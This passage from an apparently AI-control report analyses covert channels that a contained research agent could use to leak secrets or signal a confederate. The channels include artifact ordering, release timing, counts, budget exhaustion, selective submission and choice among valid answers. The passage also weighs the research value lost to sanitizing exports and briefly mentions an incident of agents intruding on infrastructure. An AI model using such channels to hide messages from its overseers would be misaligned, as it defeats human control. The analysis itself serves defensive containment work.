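These precautions do not cover every case. An agent may discover a short secret by itself, such as a flaw in widely used encryption software. It could also use a single bit to tell a confederate to start an action prepared in advance, which requires no secret. Such a signal is dangerous only if the confederate can act on it, but the operators may have no way to find out whether it can. A ledger provides almost no protection in either case.

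### Leaks outside the ledger

A ledger that counts only the information in each artifact's contents misses information carried by the series as a whole. If the agent decides the order in which the week's 200 artifacts appear, it can encode up to log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245 bits in that order, enough for four 256-bit keys, even if every artifact is clean. The exact release times can carry more. Operators can remove both channels by releasing all the artifacts together once a week and listing them in random order.

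The number of artifacts is another channel. Metere points out that an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. If it can submit anything from zero to 200 artifacts a week, the number can carry 7.7 bits a week, or about 400 a year. Operators can keep a reserve of sanitized artifacts and release the same number every week, so that outsiders learn something from the number only if the reserve runs out.

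An agent can use the leakage budget itself to send information, because submitting artifacts that use more of an annual budget will exhaust it sooner, and outsiders will notice when the exports stop. By choosing the week they stop, the agent could send up to 5.7 bits. Operators can prevent this by releasing a fixed number of artifacts and deducting a fixed amount for each type, equal to the most information an artifact of that type could carry.

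The agent's choice of which true findings to submit can also carry a message, and the message can grow quickly over a long series. Suppose the agent finishes 300 pieces of work each week and submits 200. If a confederate could recognize which pieces were missing, the selection could carry up to 271 bits, again enough for a key. To remove this choice, operators can collect all 300 pieces and pick 200 at random. The agent still decides what work to do, so the ledger needs an entry for that too.

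Operators may also overlook some channels. Browne notes in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* that analysts usually study hidden channels one at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether they have found enough of them. Browne calls a set of channels complete if together they produce the largest possible hidden flow out of the system. The Defense Department's criteria did not require developers to consider channels in combination, but Gligor recommended doing so and adding up the rates of channels that operate in parallel.

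Nobody has a complete list of the channels in a research paper. If the operators miss one that carries five bits per artifact, the laboratory's weekly total is 11,000 bits instead of the estimated 10,000. The error hardly matters for a terabyte of weights, which would still take about 14 million years to leak. But the extra 1,000 bits a week could be enough to leak an entire secret of a few hundred bits.

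## How much research value sanitizing destroys

Operators could stop all leakage by exporting nothing, but then nobody outside would benefit from the research. So when operators choose a sanitizer, they need to know how much research value each option destroys. An artifact's research value is what it lets recipients do or know that they otherwise couldn't.

### Measuring what recipients can do

Operators can measure value by giving the same task to three groups of people or AI agents. One group receives the original artifact, another the sanitized copy and the third neither. Then

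value kept = (success with the copy − success with neither) / (success with the original − success with neither)

Suppose the task is to make the new training method work on a small model. If 10 percent of teams succeed without either version of the paper, 70 percent with the agent's version and 55 percent with the sanitized one, then the agent's version raises the success rate by 60 percentage points and the sanitized one by 45, so sanitizing has kept 75 percent of the value. The result depends on the task, since a sanitized paper may be good enough for a company that wants to use the method but not for a researcher who wants to improve it.

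Text similarity is easier to measure, but it can stay high after a decisive detail is lost. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate checking program for each of 52 kinds of document. The program for recipes penalizes a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter, but not from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms. The best general-purpose measure, a GPT-5.4 judge, explained less than a quarter of the variation in these programs' scores when the two versions of a document were about the same length. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

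Reader ratings have a similar weakness. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment on more than 500 preprints in which AI reviewers gave higher scores after changes to the presentation but not to the methods or results. A sanitizer could therefore improve a paper's rating while removing a setting that readers need to make the method work.

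### Six kinds of loss

| Loss | How it could affect the new training method |
|---|---|
| Precision | Rounding hides a small but real advantage over another method |
| Essential details that nobody explained | The description leaves out a setting without which training fails |
| Surprising results | The trusted model "corrects" an unexpected finding to match what it already believes |
| Provenance (the record of how a result came about) | Recipients cannot see how many runs failed |
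| Delay | Other teams keep wasting computation while they wait |
| Work never exported | The trusted team cannot replicate the method, so it stays inside |

Even ordinary papers leave out details needed to reproduce them. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 machine learning papers and found that they fully specified only 45.4 percent of the 8,921 requirements experts had listed for reproducing them. Researchers often find the missing details in the original code, but recipients lose that source when operators replace the code with a version written from a description.

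Liu and colleagues also combined each paper and its code with the experts' notes in a structured package. AI agents correctly answered 92.6 percent of questions about settings and other technical details from the package, compared with 67.8 percent from the paper and any public code. Their success rate at reproducing results rose from 57.4 to 64.4 percent. Because only the package included the experts' notes, the test is better evidence of the value of the missing details than of the format.

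Papers also leave out most failed experiments. Liu and colleagues found that failed runs accounted for 90 percent of the total cost of 24,008 runs by AI agents on research engineering tasks. Recipients who never hear of these failures may repeat them. Trusted software should compile any list of failures for export, so that the agent cannot choose what to include.

Provenance matters most to people who want to check the work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that AI auditors looking for four kinds of flaw in AI-generated research did little better than chance with only the paper, but much better with the logs and code. Many recipients lack these records even when nothing is sanitized. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that 83 percent of the AI research systems it surveys release code, but only 38 percent release random seeds and execution records. A contained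 agent's full logs have far too many free choices to export, so the trusted team should examine them inside the containment and publish its conclusions.

### Value kept against residual capacity

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the least information that a recipient needs to reconstruct something to a given accuracy. If X is the original, Y the copy and D the largest average error the recipient will accept, this minimum is

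R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of making Y from X with average error at most D

Conveying a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ takes at least log₂(σ/e) bits, where e is the typical error the recipient accepts. Suppose that, before receiving anything, recipients would guess the savings from new training methods with a typical error of 10 percentage points. Over many such methods, one bit per method can reduce the error to 5 points at best, two bits to 2.5 and three bits to 1.25, so each further bit improves the estimate by less than the one before.

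Operators need a similar curve that gives the most value any sanitizer can keep at each level of residual capacity. If operators toss a coin to choose between two sanitizers, they keep the average of the two values and leave at most the average of the two capacities. The curve therefore never falls below a straight line between any two of its points, so it too flattens as capacity rises.

The table below adds illustrative values to the earlier figures for the 6,000-word paper.

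| Version of the paper | Bits left | Value kept for a company choosing a method | Value kept for a researcher improving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's draft | 294 | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence | 54 | 99% | 95% |
| Rewritten from an outline | 32 | 98% | 80% |
| Answers to fixed questions | 12 | 95% | 40% |

The researcher and the company both lose very little when the first 240 bits are removed, because those bits are in the choice of wording. When more bits are removed, the researcher loses much more than the company does.

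Rate-distortion theory covers all the information recipients receive, but residual capacity includes only the information the agent can control. If the operators measure the method's saving themselves, recipients can learn it to within a point or two without receiving any bits from the agent. Independent checks therefore let operators keep more research value at the same residual capacity.

### Findings that nobody could have predicted

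The hardest findings to sanitize are often the most valuable, because recipients could not have guessed them. If recipients gave a finding a probability p, learning that it is true gives them log₂(1/p) bits. A result they thought as likely as not gives them one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand result gives them about ten. A trusted model with no more information than the recipients will also give the unlikely result a low probability, and it cannot distinguish a discovery from a mistake or a hidden message using the text alone. If it removes whatever it cannot confirm, it will be most likely to remove the most valuable discoveries.

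A model may also play down a finding that it recognizes as new. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and asked six models whether anyone had already studied them. The models could search only earlier work. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8 percent. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but said that related papers had already done most of the research.

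Using a more capable trusted model may not solve this. Zyskind compared 22 models on the same papers and found that more capable models judged novelty more accurately, but their ordinary answers differed more from their judgments. Telling models to state their judgment first raised the share of plain answers only from 52 to 63 percent.

A fixed template worked much better, raising Astra's share of plain answers from 8 to 95 percent. The template stated the model's yes-or-no judgment, then used the model's separate checks of the cited papers to explain what those papers had left unanswered. The experiment tested answers to researchers' questions, not restatements of papers, so it is only indirect evidence about sanitizing. But a fixed template also leaves the agent fewer free choices, so in this case operators may be able to use it both to preserve research value and to reduce leakage.

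### When surprising results are easy to check

Many results that are hard to find are easy to verify. Suppose the operators ask an agent for the prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them may take enormous computation, but anyone can multiply them together to check. A number has only one set of prime factors, so once the sanitizer sorts them, the agent can choose only whether to answer. Operators can export the whole answer, however surprising, with at most one bit of residual capacity.

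When many answers are correct, verifying the agent's answer does not remove its choice among them. If 1,000 molecules would bind equally well to a protein, a laboratory test can confirm that the agent's molecule works, but the agent can still hide about ten bits of information in which one it picks. Drawing at random from a list the agent wrote would remove only part of this choice, as with research directions.

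Some findings are almost as hard to check as they were to make. A claim that a drug prevents dementia may take a decade to test in people. A claim that no method of a certain kind can work is hard to confirm by experiment, because an untried method might succeed. The value of a new concept may become clear only after other researchers have used it for years. For such findings, the operators must either accept some content they cannot verify or lose much of the findings' value.

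### Errors in rewritten and summarized science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general
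- changing the past tense to the present, so that a result about one sample seems to hold everywhere
- turning a finding into a recommendation

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and instructions. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Asking for accuracy did not help, and it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across all the summaries of abstracts. The Claude models did much better, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

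These models date from early 2025 or before, and some of the changes, such as a change of tense, may do little harm. But if "reduced computation in models of up to a billion parameters" becomes "reduces computation" in a description of the training method, a company could waste a very expensive training run on the method.

Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent compared with a common, more random one. This conflicts with the earlier advice to randomize the paraphraser's wording so that the agent cannot predict it. Rewriting from an outline is a compromise. The first session can extract a list of claims with little randomness, and the second can vary the wording. A checker then compares each claim in the rewrite with the list.

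A model's instructions also affect how accurately it rewrites text. *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make paragraphs more polished and compelling for a leading journal. The paragraphs already matched their evidence, but the models strengthened or otherwise changed the claims in all 45 tests. Strict rules against this reduced the rate to 60–63 percent, and most of the remaining errors were dropped hedges, such as "may". Operators should therefore ask models to restate the text rather than improve it, and use a program to flag every missing hedge.

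Even a grammar correction can change the meaning of a text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the sentence to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

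More reassuringly, *SciZoom* (2026) reports contradictions in fewer than 0.4 percent of comparisons between shorter and longer model-written summaries. The summaries may still overgeneralize often, since "the method works" does not contradict "the method worked in small models". A checker that looks only for contradictions would miss the lost qualifier.

Exporting only an abstract avoids errors introduced by rewriting, but it may make readers too confident in the findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) finds that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. The test covered one model and one publisher.

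### Damage from repeated edits

Errors accumulate when a document passes through a model many times. Laban and colleagues gave 19 models pairs of tasks in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. The three best models had lost 3 to 6 percent of the content after two edits and an average of 25 percent after 20.

Most of the damage came from a few serious failures. Among the best models, edits that each lost at least 10 percentage points accounted for more than 80 percent of the total loss. Leading models also tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it, so checking for missing items would not catch much of the damage. Damage increased with document length. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91 percent of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60 percent of those ten times as long.

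These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o preserved only 15 percent after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72 percent. Sanitizers also need far fewer than 20 edits. Still, operators should start each new attempt from the original, not from the previous attempt, and should divide long papers into sections. Erasing hidden messages through hundreds of small edits, as in the watermark experiments, could do much more damage than a single rewrite.

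How much is lost depends heavily on the type of artifact. Laban and colleagues found that 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything in Python code. Tables are riskier. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) tested four models on records from a flight-search system and found that the models restated larger tables less accurately. This is another reason to replace numbers with placeholders before paraphrasing.

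### Delay and paused research

Delay reduces an artifact's value even if it arrives intact. Suppose a finding loses half its value every six months because other researchers catch up. A week's delay reduces its value by about 3 percent, and a three-month delay for replication reduces it by 29 percent. If the value halves every four weeks, as it might for a warning about a software flaw, the finding loses 16 percent in one week.

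Security measures can also slow research. On July 21, two days after it discovered its agents' intrusion, OpenAI (2026) announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the vulnerabilities. In August, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It described "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the loss.

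These delays came from repairing and strengthening containment after a failure, so they are a poor guide to how much sanitizing exports ordinarily hinders research. But they do show that avoiding the slowdown from good controls may lead to a sudden halt in research.

### An experiment to measure the loss

An experiment could measure value and leakage together:

1. Choose finished projects by AI agents whose results are unpublished and already replicated. Ask experts to predict the results, to identify the surprising ones.
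2. Plant harmless random bits as markers in the wording, order, spare digits and selection of results.
3. Apply each sanitizer at several strengths, such as the three ways of rewriting a paper.
4. Have a decoder that knows the encodings recover as many markers as it can.
5. Give fresh teams the original, a sanitized copy or neither. Record whether they reach the original result within a fixed budget, and how quickly.

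Each sanitizer then gives one point on a curve of research value against capacity. The measured capacity is only a lower bound, as in any test with known encodings. The experimenters should also report surprising results separately, since a good average could hide heavy losses among them.

The comparison needs a group that works from the original artifact, because teams can fail for reasons other than sanitizing. Salunkhe and colleagues describe an agent whose copy of a paper's baseline method scored 54 percent instead of 61, but which kept building on it. Another agent tested an easier variant than it was supposed to. Graders should therefore check that each team tested the right claim.

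If 60 percent of teams succeed with one version and 50 percent with another, the experiment would need about 385 independent attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using teams of AI agents could make that many attempts affordable, with a smaller number of human teams to check whether the results also hold for people.

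The closest existing study, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), measures value but not leakage. It used AI agents to rebuild the results of 48 papers in economics and political science. A language model first extracted a description of each paper's methods without the results. The agents received this description, the original data and blank tables, but not the paper or its code.

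The best agent gave 91 percent of the coefficients (the estimated effects) the right sign, compared with 68 percent for always guessing "positive". Suppose people could only guess "positive" without the description, but would get every sign right with the original. The description then kept 23 of the 32 percentage points between guessing and a perfect score, or 72 percent of the value for this task. More than 80 percent of the agent's coefficients fell within the original margin of error. These figures leave out the 14 percent of coefficients the agent did not produce.

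Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of errors to papers that did not fully describe their methods. One paper did not disclose that its data coded Democrats as 200, and an agent guessed 100. An AI system made these attributions, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked. In a small test of a second kind of description, a looser format lowered the average grade by about a third of a step, within the normal variation between runs.

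The *STEGOGUARD-LM* experiments measured how many hidden messages survived sanitizing and how many clean texts the sanitizer altered. They did not test what readers could still do with the altered texts.

### Costs for the four artifacts

The table below compares one strong treatment for each artifact in the running example. The bits are the illustrative figures from earlier sections.

| Artifact | Treatment | Bits left | Main loss | Main cost |
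|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Rewrite from an outline | 32 | Nuance, and possibly surprising findings | A specialist's time to check the claims |
| Code | Rewrite from a description | 3 | Unexplained details and optimizations | Programming and testing |
| Results table | Round, and retrain the five smallest models | 40 | Small differences between methods | Five small training runs |
| Checkpoint | Retrain from the sanitized recipe | 7 | The agent's exact weights | About three processor-days |

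The checkpoint is the best artifact to sanitize first. The operators use three processor-days to retrain it, which reduces its capacity from 16 billion bits to 7, and most recipients lose nothing they need. This ranking could change for a much larger model, which takes far more computation to retrain.

The code is also a good candidate, because the method is only three lines long. The paper needs the most attention from experts, because a trusted model can change its meaning without leaving an obvious sign.

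Replicating the claim with nine pairs of runs takes another 56 processor-days, far more than retraining the checkpoint. But it also gives recipients independent evidence that the method works, which the agent's own package lacked. The sanitized package could therefore be more valuable than the original to a company that would not have trusted the agent's figures.
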